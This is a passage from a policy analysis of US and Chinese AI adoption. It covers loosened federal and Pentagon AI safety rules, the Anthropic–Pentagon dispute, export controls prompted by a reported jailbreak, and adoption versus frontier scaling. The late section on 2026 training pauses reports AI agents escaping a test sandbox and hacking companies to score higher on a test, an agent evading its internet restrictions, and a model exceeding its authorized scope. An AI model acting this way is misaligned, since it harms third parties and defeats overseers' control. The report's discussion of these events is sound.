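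The commission's other advice has been about frontier models and chips. In November 2024, its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, MeriTalk reported. The AI chapter of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's attempt to control every layer of the technology, from chips to models. The commission also warned that the Chinese army was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. That week the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely through data centers in countries like Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Unlike the commission's advice, the rule is binding, but it responds to China's access to compute rather than to its government's adoption of AI.

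### Chinese models in American companies

Congress has reacted most directly to Americans' use of Chinese AI. In April 2026, two House committees began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Anysphere makes the programming tool Cursor and built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. The committees also considered whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

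The joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees think models will be harder to remove, because anyone can copy, modify and rename them. The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids (Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative".

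These proposals meet the first two conditions for a reaction, though the users who worried the committees were American. The chairmen also complain that the State Council ordered an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", which closely matches the AI+ guidance's call for "internationally influential" open-source projects. So one part of China's adoption drive seems to have helped prompt an American proposal that would require more capable models, because an American developer would have to train a strong open model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance.

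Congress might have asked for such a model anyway, since the Action Plan had called for leading American open models in July 2025, before both the AI+ guidance and the investigation. The proposed bans are more likely to be a reaction, because there would be little reason to remove Chinese models that nobody used. All of these are recommendations from two Republican chairmen, not laws.

The committees' main complaint would also disappear if China used AI just as widely at home but kept its models to itself. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the USCC, gives Americans a reason to care about both China's domestic use of AI and its release of models. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models, so users around the world adopt them, which leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the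 sharing platform Hugging Face. Luong argues that this open strategy also reinforces China's industrial dominance.

### What Chinese officials cite

China's State Council doesn't name the United States or any other rival in its AI+ guidance, and it gives no foreign figure that China has to beat. The guidance says, in translation, that by 2027 China will "take the lead" in integrating AI with six fields, including industry and public governance. This could mean that China will do so before other countries, or that these six fields will adopt AI before the rest of the Chinese economy.

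On November 3, 2026, the NDRC, China's planning agency, claimed that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its application. People's Daily Online (2026) reported that officials cited as evidence more than 10,000 advanced smart factories and more than 8,000 local medical institutions connected to AI services that analyze scans, but the officials did not name a country that had fewer. China may well be ahead on such totals because of its size, but they are weak evidence of whether a typical Chinese clinic uses more AI than an American one.

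The State Council had plenty of domestic reasons for AI+, such as elder care, public services and a shortage of workers for some jobs. It also wanted the "intelligent economy" to become a major source of growth by 2030. China needs new sources of growth because its property market collapsed in 2022 and domestic demand has been weak. Since then it has relied on export manufacturing, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). Factory owners with few customers at home have good reason to cut costs with AI, regardless of what American factories do.

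AI policies adopted for domestic reasons can still affect other countries. If AI makes Chinese exports cheaper, an American manufacturer may lose orders and ask the US government for help. American officials could then respond to a Chinese policy that was not aimed at the United States.

Chinese officials are more open about the rivalry when they talk about the technology itself. In September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin presented AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and he is pushing for an AI industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. That push is easier to explain as a response to American chip controls than as a response to Americans' use of chatbots.

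The employment guidelines of October 2026 direct officials to manage the pace of AI in labor-intensive industries. This also suggests that Beijing doesn't feel forced to match American adoption, because a government that thought it was losing an urgent race to adopt AI would be less likely to slow adoption in its textile factories to protect jobs.

### Why surveys disagree about who is ahead

CSIS brings together three surveys that compare the two countries:

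| Survey | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among survey respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The SAS and Microsoft results could both be right, because the surveys count different things. An organization may count as a user as soon as one department tries a chatbot, even if most of its employees never do. Suppose two countries each have ten companies of 100 employees. In the first country, eight companies use AI, with ten users in each. In the second, six companies use it, with 30 users in each. The first country has the higher share of companies using AI (80 percent to 60 percent), but the second has the higher share of employees using it (18 percent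 to 8 percent).

"Using" AI can also mean different things. SAS found China well ahead in using generative AI, but the United States slightly ahead in fully implementing it. McKinsey's totals also combine different kinds of use. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents regularly used AI for work and another 31 percent used it both for work and in their personal lives. In North America, the figures were 15 and 42 percent. McKinsey's regions are also larger than the two countries, since Greater China usually includes Taiwan and Hong Kong, and North America includes Canada.

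CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that China has 150.4 million AI users and the United States has 57.9 million, although a larger share of people in the United States use AI. Chinese officials counted more than 700 million users of generative AI in 2026, over four times the estimate based on Microsoft's data. One year's growth probably can't explain the whole gap. The Chinese count may include children, retired people and anyone who has tried an AI feature on a phone. If Microsoft relied on data from its own products, it may also have missed people who use only Chinese apps.

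Newer figures have not settled the matter. Counterpoint Research's *Measuring China's AI Diffusion Velocity Lead Over the US* (July 2026) presented China as ahead in the speed of diffusion, but a country can adopt AI faster than another and still use it less. This would happen if the share of people using AI rose from 10 to 20 percent in one country and from 30 to 36 percent in the other over the same year.

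The official figures for 2026 are also hard to compare, because the Chinese figure covers only larger manufacturers, while the American one includes small firms in every industry. More than 30 percent of those Chinese manufacturers use AI, compared with 22 percent of American firms, so an American official could conclude that China is ahead. But the American firms that used AI last winter accounted for 32 percent of employment, and by that measure the two countries would be about level.

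An official who wants to speed up adoption can therefore find a number that puts the other country ahead. An American official could cite the 83 percent of Chinese organizations in the SAS survey, and a Chinese official could cite Microsoft's 26.3 percent of working-age Americans. Even a favorable number may not reassure them, because leaders also cite keeping a lead as a reason to hurry.

The comparison is harder still because some American companies use Chinese models. CSIS points out that when Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers, surveys count it as American adoption. American officials might be pleased that an American company uses AI well, or alarmed that it depends on China.

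### Country rankings

A ranking could create competition even between countries that gain nothing by beating each other, because only one can be first. If several countries doubled the number of hospitals that use AI, one of them could still fall in the ranking, and its health minister might have to explain why.

How a ranking measures AI adoption would affect what governments do to improve their place in it. If it counted people who use AI, a government could rise by giving every civil servant a chatbot. If it counted tokens, the government would gain more from agents that run all day. These agents need much more compute than chatbots, so governments competing on tokens would send more money to chipmakers and perhaps to frontier developers.

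Chinese provinces already compete with each other over AI in manufacturing, and their leaders have a reason to do so because Beijing decides their promotions. An American president has no superior who could promote or dismiss him based on how the country ranks against China, although voters and opponents might hold a poor ranking against him.

There is much less evidence that national governments respond to international rankings of AI use. Neither the American plan's section on adoption nor the AI+ guidance cites one. The NDRC's claim to lead the world shows that its officials value first place, but they based the claim on their own totals. Research firms also have a commercial interest in presenting AI adoption as a contest. Counterpoint Research promotes its comparison by saying that diffusion is becoming as important to competitive advantage as the performance of frontier models.

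### What evidence would decide

Documents show that the House committees responded to Chinese models and the USCC to Chinese robots, although both only gave advice. The idea that either government has promoted AI in its hospitals, factories or offices because the other was doing so is still an inference from the general language of rivalry. This inference is more plausible for the armed forces, which routinely plan around what an opponent can do and keep much of that planning secret.

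Drafts and budget requests would be the best evidence, because they show what officials wanted before they could cite a rival's actions as a reason. If the NDRC raised its 2030 target soon after an American announcement, and earlier drafts had kept the old number, the change would be hard to explain except as a reaction to the announcement.

Researchers could also compare where each government pushes AI adoption hardest. If the US government were reacting to Chinese adoption, it should concentrate on areas where China is clearly ahead, such as factory robots. The Action Plan has a section on manufacturing, but its main example of slow adoption is American healthcare. Another test is whether countries with no serious rival in AI set similar targets and subsidies at about the same time. If they do, rivalry is probably not the main reason for adoption drives.

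The Pentagon's comparisons with its rivals could eventually show whether rivalry drives military adoption. If the Pentagon spent more on AI after finding that the Chinese army was ahead, and less after finding the opposite, rivalry would be driving adoption. If it spent more every year whatever its analysts found, it would mainly be using the comparisons to justify decisions it had already made.

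## Whether urgency loosens the safety conditions on government use

A government that wants to deploy AI quickly can do so by testing it less. The United States has relaxed some of its AI safety rules for civilian agencies since 2024, and the Pentagon has ordered larger changes, citing the need for speed. But officials who depend on AI also have reason to want it to be reliable, and in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted two frontier models on security grounds.

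### Rules for civilian agencies

Under President Biden, federal agencies followed a March 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025, Russell Vought, the office's director under President Trump, replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

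Both memoranda apply their strictest rules to AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Vought calls this "high-impact AI". A program that decides which CT scans a veterans' hospital reads first would probably qualify. The hospital must still test such a program before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who rely on it. If the hospital can't control the risks, it must stop using the program.

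Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the waiver process also remains. In 2024, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Vought kept this test almost word for word, and agencies must still publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it.

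But several other checks became weaker or disappeared:

| Check | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | The reviewer confirms that the AI works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The reviewer comments on the impact assessment |
| Human review after launch | At least once a year, with new tests | "Periodic", where feasible |
| Tests for unequal performance across demographic groups | Required for AI that affects rights | No separate requirement |
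| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required for AI that affects rights | Not among the minimum practices |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required for AI that affects rights, where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline for compliance | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

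People can still appeal, but that right is less useful without the notice. A veteran who loses a benefit because a program misread his file may not know that a program was involved.

Haste explains some of these changes better than others. Exempting pilots saves time, and so does a new procedure for uses that the budget office presumes to be high-impact. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could reject that presumption, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to the budget office within 30 days. Now another official can do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and the budget office receives the decision only if it asks. The administration probably dropped the demographic tests more because it opposes diversity programs than to save time. The Action Plan also told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks.

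The chief AI officers' job has changed too. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet saying they are "to serve as change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy." The same officers decide whether a safety test is too great an obstacle, which can conflict with promoting AI. They already had to remove barriers under Biden, so the conflict isn't new, but the emphasis has shifted toward promotion. If agencies now grant many more waivers under nearly the same criteria, the published summaries should show the increase.

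Vought's memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so the armed forces can set their own conditions for much of what they use.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

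Hegseth didn't define alignment or estimate either risk, and he made no exception for weapons. His strategy covers seven leading projects, including the chatbot platform GenAI.mil and a network of AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Hegseth's judgment could easily be right for office work. If a program drafts a poor repair schedule, a mechanic can correct it, and waiting another month for the program leaves vehicles idle. But an error in choosing targets could kill civilians before anyone notices. The strategy applies the same judgment to both, so recognizing the difference falls to individual program leaders.

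The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department must eliminate. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a department directive, not a statute, and the strategy doesn't say whether the board may waive it. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

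Program managers also have a personal reason to hurry. The Pentagon's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The strategy includes no comparable measure of safety. A manager who spends an extra month on tests falls behind on speed and gets little credit for any accident the tests prevent.

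The strategy shows what Hegseth ordered, but not how many tests the Pentagon has since shortened or skipped. Records of the board's waivers would be better evidence of that. Hegseth calls military AI a race several times, but the public part of the strategy names no rival country and gives no figure for anyone else's use of AI. His urgency seems to come from a general belief that there is a race, unless the classified annexes contain something more specific.

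Six months earlier, the Action Plan had called for the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively but also to keep refining its frameworks for responsible AI. Hegseth reinterpreted "responsible AI" to mean models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' limits on lawful military use. He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services.

### The dispute with Anthropic

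Anthropic, which had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025, would not accept such terms for its Claude models. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

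The talks failed. In February 2026, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labeled it a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government usually reserves this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries and had reportedly never before applied it publicly to an American company (News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026)). The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department.

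Anthropic sued, arguing that the government had retaliated against it for opposing certain uses of its AI, violated its right to free speech and bypassed the normal process for canceling contracts. The Pentagon replied that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. Claude might refuse a commander's request for something that the Pentagon considered lawful and had paid for.

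The government had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

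Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent it from doing necessary work. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

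The ruling doesn't stop civilian agencies from using Claude, and GSA still lists it at a discount.

The dispute is weaker evidence about urgency than it may seem, because a government under no time pressure could have made the same demand. The demand for "any lawful use" appears in a strategy about speed, but Hegseth justified it by saying that suppliers' rules might limit lawful operations, not that they caused delays. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether a company or the government should decide what military AI may do.

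### Export controls on the same company

The government also regulates Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for all customers.

Fable was a version of the Mythos model with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the public. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had told the government about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that would give Fable's users the abilities of Mythos, which is unusually good at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

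In late June, the Commerce Department let about 100 American organizations resume using Mythos, and it lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

The controls may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. The government gave a different reason for them, and the White House also asked OpenAI, which had kept its Pentagon work, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. But Anthropic had to negotiate the return of its best models with an administration it was suing. A company in that position can't rule out that its next license will depend on how it behaves as a supplier.

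Within about four months, the government punished Anthropic for the restrictions in Claude and then suspended Fable because its restrictions were too easy to bypass. The two demands are compatible, since the Pentagon wanted freedom for its own personnel and the Commerce Department wanted to keep hackers out. A developer could meet both by giving the military a less restricted model than the public gets.

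A state that both buys from a company and regulates it can misuse either role. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms goes elsewhere, but the Pentagon could also tell its contractors not to use Claude in their work for the department. The government might also be too lenient with a company that accepts its terms, because it relies on that company's product. Many Pentagon employees, for example, use Google's Gemini through GenAI.mil. If someone found a serious jailbreak in Gemini, officials would know that suspending it could disrupt the Pentagon's own work.

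### Caution and trial and error in China

China's State Council asked for both caution and experimentation in its AI+ guidance, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It told officials to introduce AI in government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way, and called for the orderly spread of AI that assists with medical diagnosis. But it also asked them to "accelerate" the use of AI in public tenders and internet governance, where mistakes could deprive a company of a contract or silence someone who had broken no rule.

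The State Council also called for better systems for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in a passage on developing AI applications. In Chinese policy, fault tolerance usually means not punishing people for honest mistakes. The guidance doesn't specify which mistakes would qualify, or whether the clause protects officials who use AI to make decisions about the public.

Caution and fault tolerance are compatible. An official could let engineers make mistakes with a diagnostic tool at a pilot base, where no patient depends on it, and introduce it into hospitals slowly. But a provincial leader whose superiors compare provinces on AI use may give more weight to fault tolerance than to caution.

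The guidance has a separate clause on security, which names risks such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and calls for monitoring, warnings and emergency responses, with different rules for different levels of risk. It doesn't list the steps that a city must complete before using AI to decide who receives a benefit, whereas Vought's memorandum gives American agencies such a list. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guidance is a national strategy that leaves detailed rules to other documents. The guidance also tells officials to "optimize" China's existing system of AI security assessments, which could mean making the assessments stricter or only making them faster.

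Beijing's employment guidelines of October 2026 show that it will slow the use of AI in some workplaces, but to protect jobs rather than to address unsafe government systems. A case in which a city rushed an AI service into use and then had to restrict it after it made mistakes would be stronger evidence.

### The demand for reliable AI

Using AI more widely can also make a government more careful, because it learns what it can't yet trust AI to do. The US federal government's Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), recommends research to make AI predictable enough for the armed forces to rely on.

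Under the proposal, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead this work with help from NIST and the National Science Foundation. The program would study interpretability (how models arrive at their outputs), ways to control AI systems, and robustness against people who try to trick them. Academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems at a hackathon. The proposal also calls for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, and for places to test new systems safely in fields such as transportation and healthcare.

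Such research could make frontier development safer too. A method that explains why a model mistook a bus for a tank might also help a laboratory find out whether its newest model is deceiving it. A military that wanted dependable tools could therefore fund some of the safety research that critics of the race want.

But the plan doesn't specify an amount for the research, and it isn't clear how much the government has spent on it since. Researchers could check DARPA's contracts and the science foundation's grants, but they would also have to confirm that the money was new, since agencies can list existing projects under a new program.

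A military that finds a model unpredictable can fund work to make it more predictable or accept the risk. The Action Plan leaned toward the first option, and Hegseth leaned toward the second in January 2026. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon also wanted reliability, but by that it mainly meant that a model should carry out every lawful order, which doesn't keep the model from misunderstanding one.

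Civilian agencies may create a steadier demand for reliability. Under Vought's memorandum, a hospital that can't inspect a supplier's code is to test the AI in other ways, such as by asking it questions and studying the answers. A supplier whose product fails should lose the sale. The new exemption for pilots weakens this pressure, because an agency may already be using the product before the full tests begin.

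### From careless use to careless development

The Pentagon can use a finished model carelessly without making its developer any less careful with the next one. The clearest written link between the Pentagon's use of models and how carefully developers build them is Hegseth's demand that suppliers be able to deploy their latest models at the Pentagon within 30 days of public release, which he made "a primary procurement criterion".

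The rule leaves the Pentagon little time for its own tests. It doesn't limit testing before release, because the 30 days begin when the model is released publicly. A developer could spend three more months on safety tests before release without breaking the rule, but during those months it would be offering the Pentagon an older model while a competitor might have a newer one. Hegseth wrote that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". A developer that wants military contracts therefore has some reason to release new models often.

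The demand for "any lawful use" could also affect how developers build models. The appeals court noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", so satisfying the Pentagon might have required a different version of the model as well as a changed contract. A developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to refuse the government's next request, even if it concerns safety, such as skipping tests for loss of control, rather than limits on surveillance.

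The Pentagon's influence is limited because its known payments are tiny compared with the developers' revenue, and Anthropic kept growing quickly after it lost military work. The export controls also worked against looser safety conditions, since they delayed the use of two frontier models and led Anthropic to promise further security work. In the same month, Trump told national security agencies to move faster on AI, so an administration can speed up its own use of AI while delaying a developer's release.

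None of this shows that a developer has shortened its safety tests to win or keep a government contract. Researchers could test for this by comparing how long developers tested their models before and after January 2026. Anthropic would be a useful comparison because the Pentagon excluded it soon afterward. If testing times fell at the Pentagon's suppliers but not at Anthropic, military demand would be a plausible cause. If they fell everywhere, commercial competition would be the likelier explanation, since it affects Anthropic as much as the others.

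## Whether adoption policy can be separated from frontier-scaling policy

Some governments want AI in their hospitals but fear a race to build more powerful models. Whether they can adopt AI without speeding up that race depends on what they buy, subsidize and teach, and on whether they have any way to slow frontier developers directly.

### Degrees of separability

Adoption policy is separable from frontier-scaling policy to the degree that a state can raise AI adoption without speeding up frontier scaling. The two would be fully separable if a state could, for example, double the number of hospitals that use AI without changing any frontier developer's schedule. They would be inseparable if every increase in use sped up frontier scaling in proportion, however the state brought it about. If they are partly separable, more use leads to some extra scaling, and the state can influence how much.

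A rough measure of this is how much frontier developers add to their research and training for each public dollar spent on adoption. Suppose a developer keeps 40 cents of each dollar after paying to serve its customers and spends half of that on research and training. A government that bought $100 million of frontier subscriptions would add $20 million to frontier scaling. If it spent only $20 million on subscriptions and the other $80 million on training staff and on small models that run on hospitals' own computers, it would add about $4 million. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that two adoption drives with the same budget can add very different amounts to frontier scaling.

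The measure does not capture effects that come later or through other governments. A nurse who learns to use a current model may later ask for a newer one, and a heavily publicized announcement may alarm a rival government even if the money pays for classroom teachers.

### Comparing the instruments

Nobody has measured the effects of these instruments side by side, so the order in the table is based on where the money and chips are likely to go.

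| Instrument | Push to frontier scaling | What could reduce the push |
|---|---|---|
| Training workers | Very small | Teaching skills that work with any supplier's model |
| Setting standards | Very small, or even negative | Covering safety tests as well as compatibility |
| Opening public data | Small | Releasing data for particular tasks |
| Favoring small or open models | Small | Paying for their use and not for training new ones |
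| Buying models already released | Moderate | Letting buyers keep an older version |
| Buying early access to the newest model | Large | Paying for test results instead of early delivery |
| Subsidizing data centers | Largest | Favoring chips and sites that suit inference |

Most of the money for training workers goes to teachers and colleges. It reaches frontier developers only if the trained workers later persuade their employers to buy more AI. A course built around one company's chatbot makes that more likely, and partly serves as advertising for the chatbot.

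Standards can speed up adoption while slowing the release of new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has introduced standards for AI agents, according to Brookings. A hospital could buy an agent sooner if it knew the agent had passed a respected test, and a developer whose agent failed would have to fix it before releasing it.

How much opening government data helps general models depends on the data. Thousands of labeled CT scans help engineers build a tool that finds tumors but do little to improve a general model. A national archive of books would improve it more. In its AI+ guidance, the State Council asked for an "application-oriented approach" to datasets, which favors data like the scans, but it also wanted publicly funded projects to release copyrighted content lawfully. Once a state publishes data, it can't easily find out who trains on it.

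Even free models can earn their developers money later. Brookings explains that Chinese companies give models away partly to sell services around them. It also suggests that the US government offer laboratories grants or cheap compute to develop strong open models. If those models were meant to match the best closed ones, the government would be paying for frontier scaling to raise adoption.

Buying a released model brings its developer revenue, but a contract can limit what else the developer gains. America.gov, the federal chatbot, requires zero data retention, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Under such a policy, a supplier doesn't keep what users type, so it can't train its next model on that text. A buyer could also ask to keep using a tested version for several years, and the developer would then earn money without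 having to replace that version.

A customer that always wants the newest model rewards developers for releasing quickly. Suppose two developers finish equally good models on the same day, and one releases its model immediately while the other tests for two more months. The first developer gets two months of sales to that customer before the second releases anything. The Pentagon's demand for new models within 30 days of release has some of this effect.

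A data center adds compute directly, and its owner can later use it for something else. A state could make the compute it subsidizes less useful for large training runs by funding many small sites near users. Those runs work best when thousands of chips sit close together, while separate sites can handle hospitals' requests. But the owner could move its customers to the subsidized sites and train models on the chips this frees elsewhere. The small sites could also do the inference involved in training reasoning models.

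### Europe, Britain and Singapore

Governments that don't lead at the frontier should find it easiest to separate adoption policy from frontier-scaling policy, because their hospitals can use foreign models and they have few frontier developers to speed up. Yet the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore have all combined adoption with compute or models of their own.

The European Commission's Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, promotes AI in about ten industries and the public sector, using roughly €1 billion from existing programs. It also includes a Frontier AI Initiative to bring together Europe's leading developers and researchers. The strategy can't have caused the Commission's main compute program, which was announced earlier. In February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000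 advanced chips each, to train very large models.

The Commission's reasons included dependence on foreign technology. A hospital in Lyon that relies on an American model could lose access to it because of a decision made in Washington, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

Britain put AI adoption and frontier scaling into one document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The technology investor Matt Clifford, who wrote it, told public services to look for useful AI, try it in pilots and quickly expand what worked. He also recommended increasing public research compute at least twentyfold by 2030, setting up zones where data centers could get planning permission faster, and creating a unit to support British AI companies. The government wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it, partly for economic growth and partly for some influence over the technology.

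Singapore announced a much smaller program in December 2023, worth S$70 million (about US$52 million), to develop language models suited to Southeast Asia, because Western models handled the region's languages and customs poorly. In November 2025 the national program AI Singapore based a new version of its SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting an open model costs far less than training a frontier model, and Brookings reports that developers from Japan to Africa are also adapting Chinese models.

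All three governments had reasons to build their own AI that had little to do with reaching superintelligence first, but what a data center can do doesn't depend on why it was built. The European gigafactories could add another serious competitor at the frontier, whereas SEA-LION probably won't. A government that mainly wants a model that understands Malay or respects local privacy law can adapt an open model, as Singapore did, as long as someone else keeps releasing good ones.

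### China under chip restrictions

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether AI adoption can grow while training compute is scarce. Chinese firms have greatly increased their use of AI despite the controls, so a country evidently doesn't need the largest training clusters to spread AI through its factories.

Scarcity also led Chinese developers to make models cheaper to run. Brookings describes several methods, including quantization, which stores each of a model's parameters with less precision. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 100 gigabytes at 8 bits and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. A hospital could then run the smaller version on fewer or cheaper chips, with little or no loss of accuracy if the developer quantizes the model well.

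But the same methods help frontier research. Moonshot used quantization in training a frontier-level reasoning model. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses "sparse attention", in which the model compares each new piece of text with only some of the earlier text. Brookings reports that V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. Brookings thinks copying the outputs of American models may explain some of this, but not all. The controls made compute scarcer, and Chinese developers responded by getting more out of each chip.

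The case also provides less clear evidence than an experiment would. The controls limit China's access to the best chips, but its total computing power still grew quickly in 2026. The controls have probably also held back some adoption, because laboratories with more chips could have served more factories.

The Chinese government did not choose to separate adoption from frontier scaling either. Its AI+ program funds chips and very large clusters, and it has limited imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own "chip stack", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, US export controls will have delayed Chinese frontier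 scaling but made it harder for Washington to restrain later.

Restricting a rival's chips can also make the rivalry worse. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American rule of November 16 on remote access to advanced chips. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese companies that rent chips to answer customers' questions lose access along with those that train frontier models.

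### What users kept during the 2026 pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

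According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

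Customers appear to have kept their existing products and soon got new ones. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, the day after its announcement. News broke the same day that the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. So a developer can stop part of its training without taking AI away from hospitals, at least for a few weeks.

The pauses were too short to show what would happen over a year. A developer with a finished but unreleased model still has something new to sell while training stops. In a longer pause, it would run out of new models, and customers might not stay with the old ones. Investors might also be less willing to fund data centers if they expected a long delay.

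OpenAI later announced a broader pause. After an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions on September 20, the company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Tool use means letting a model run code, browse websites or operate other software. News reports described this as a pause in training, and OpenAI went ahead with usage-based sales to federal agencies in October. But OpenAI's researchers use AI agents in their work, so pausing those agents restricts both AI use and research.

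Users felt a more direct effect when OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. A hospital waiting for it had to keep using an older model but lost no existing service. In June, by contrast, Anthropic's customers lost two released models because of export rules about who could use them, but the rules did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Governments and companies can therefore restrict either use or training for a while without restricting the other.

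### Proposals to slow scaling while use continues

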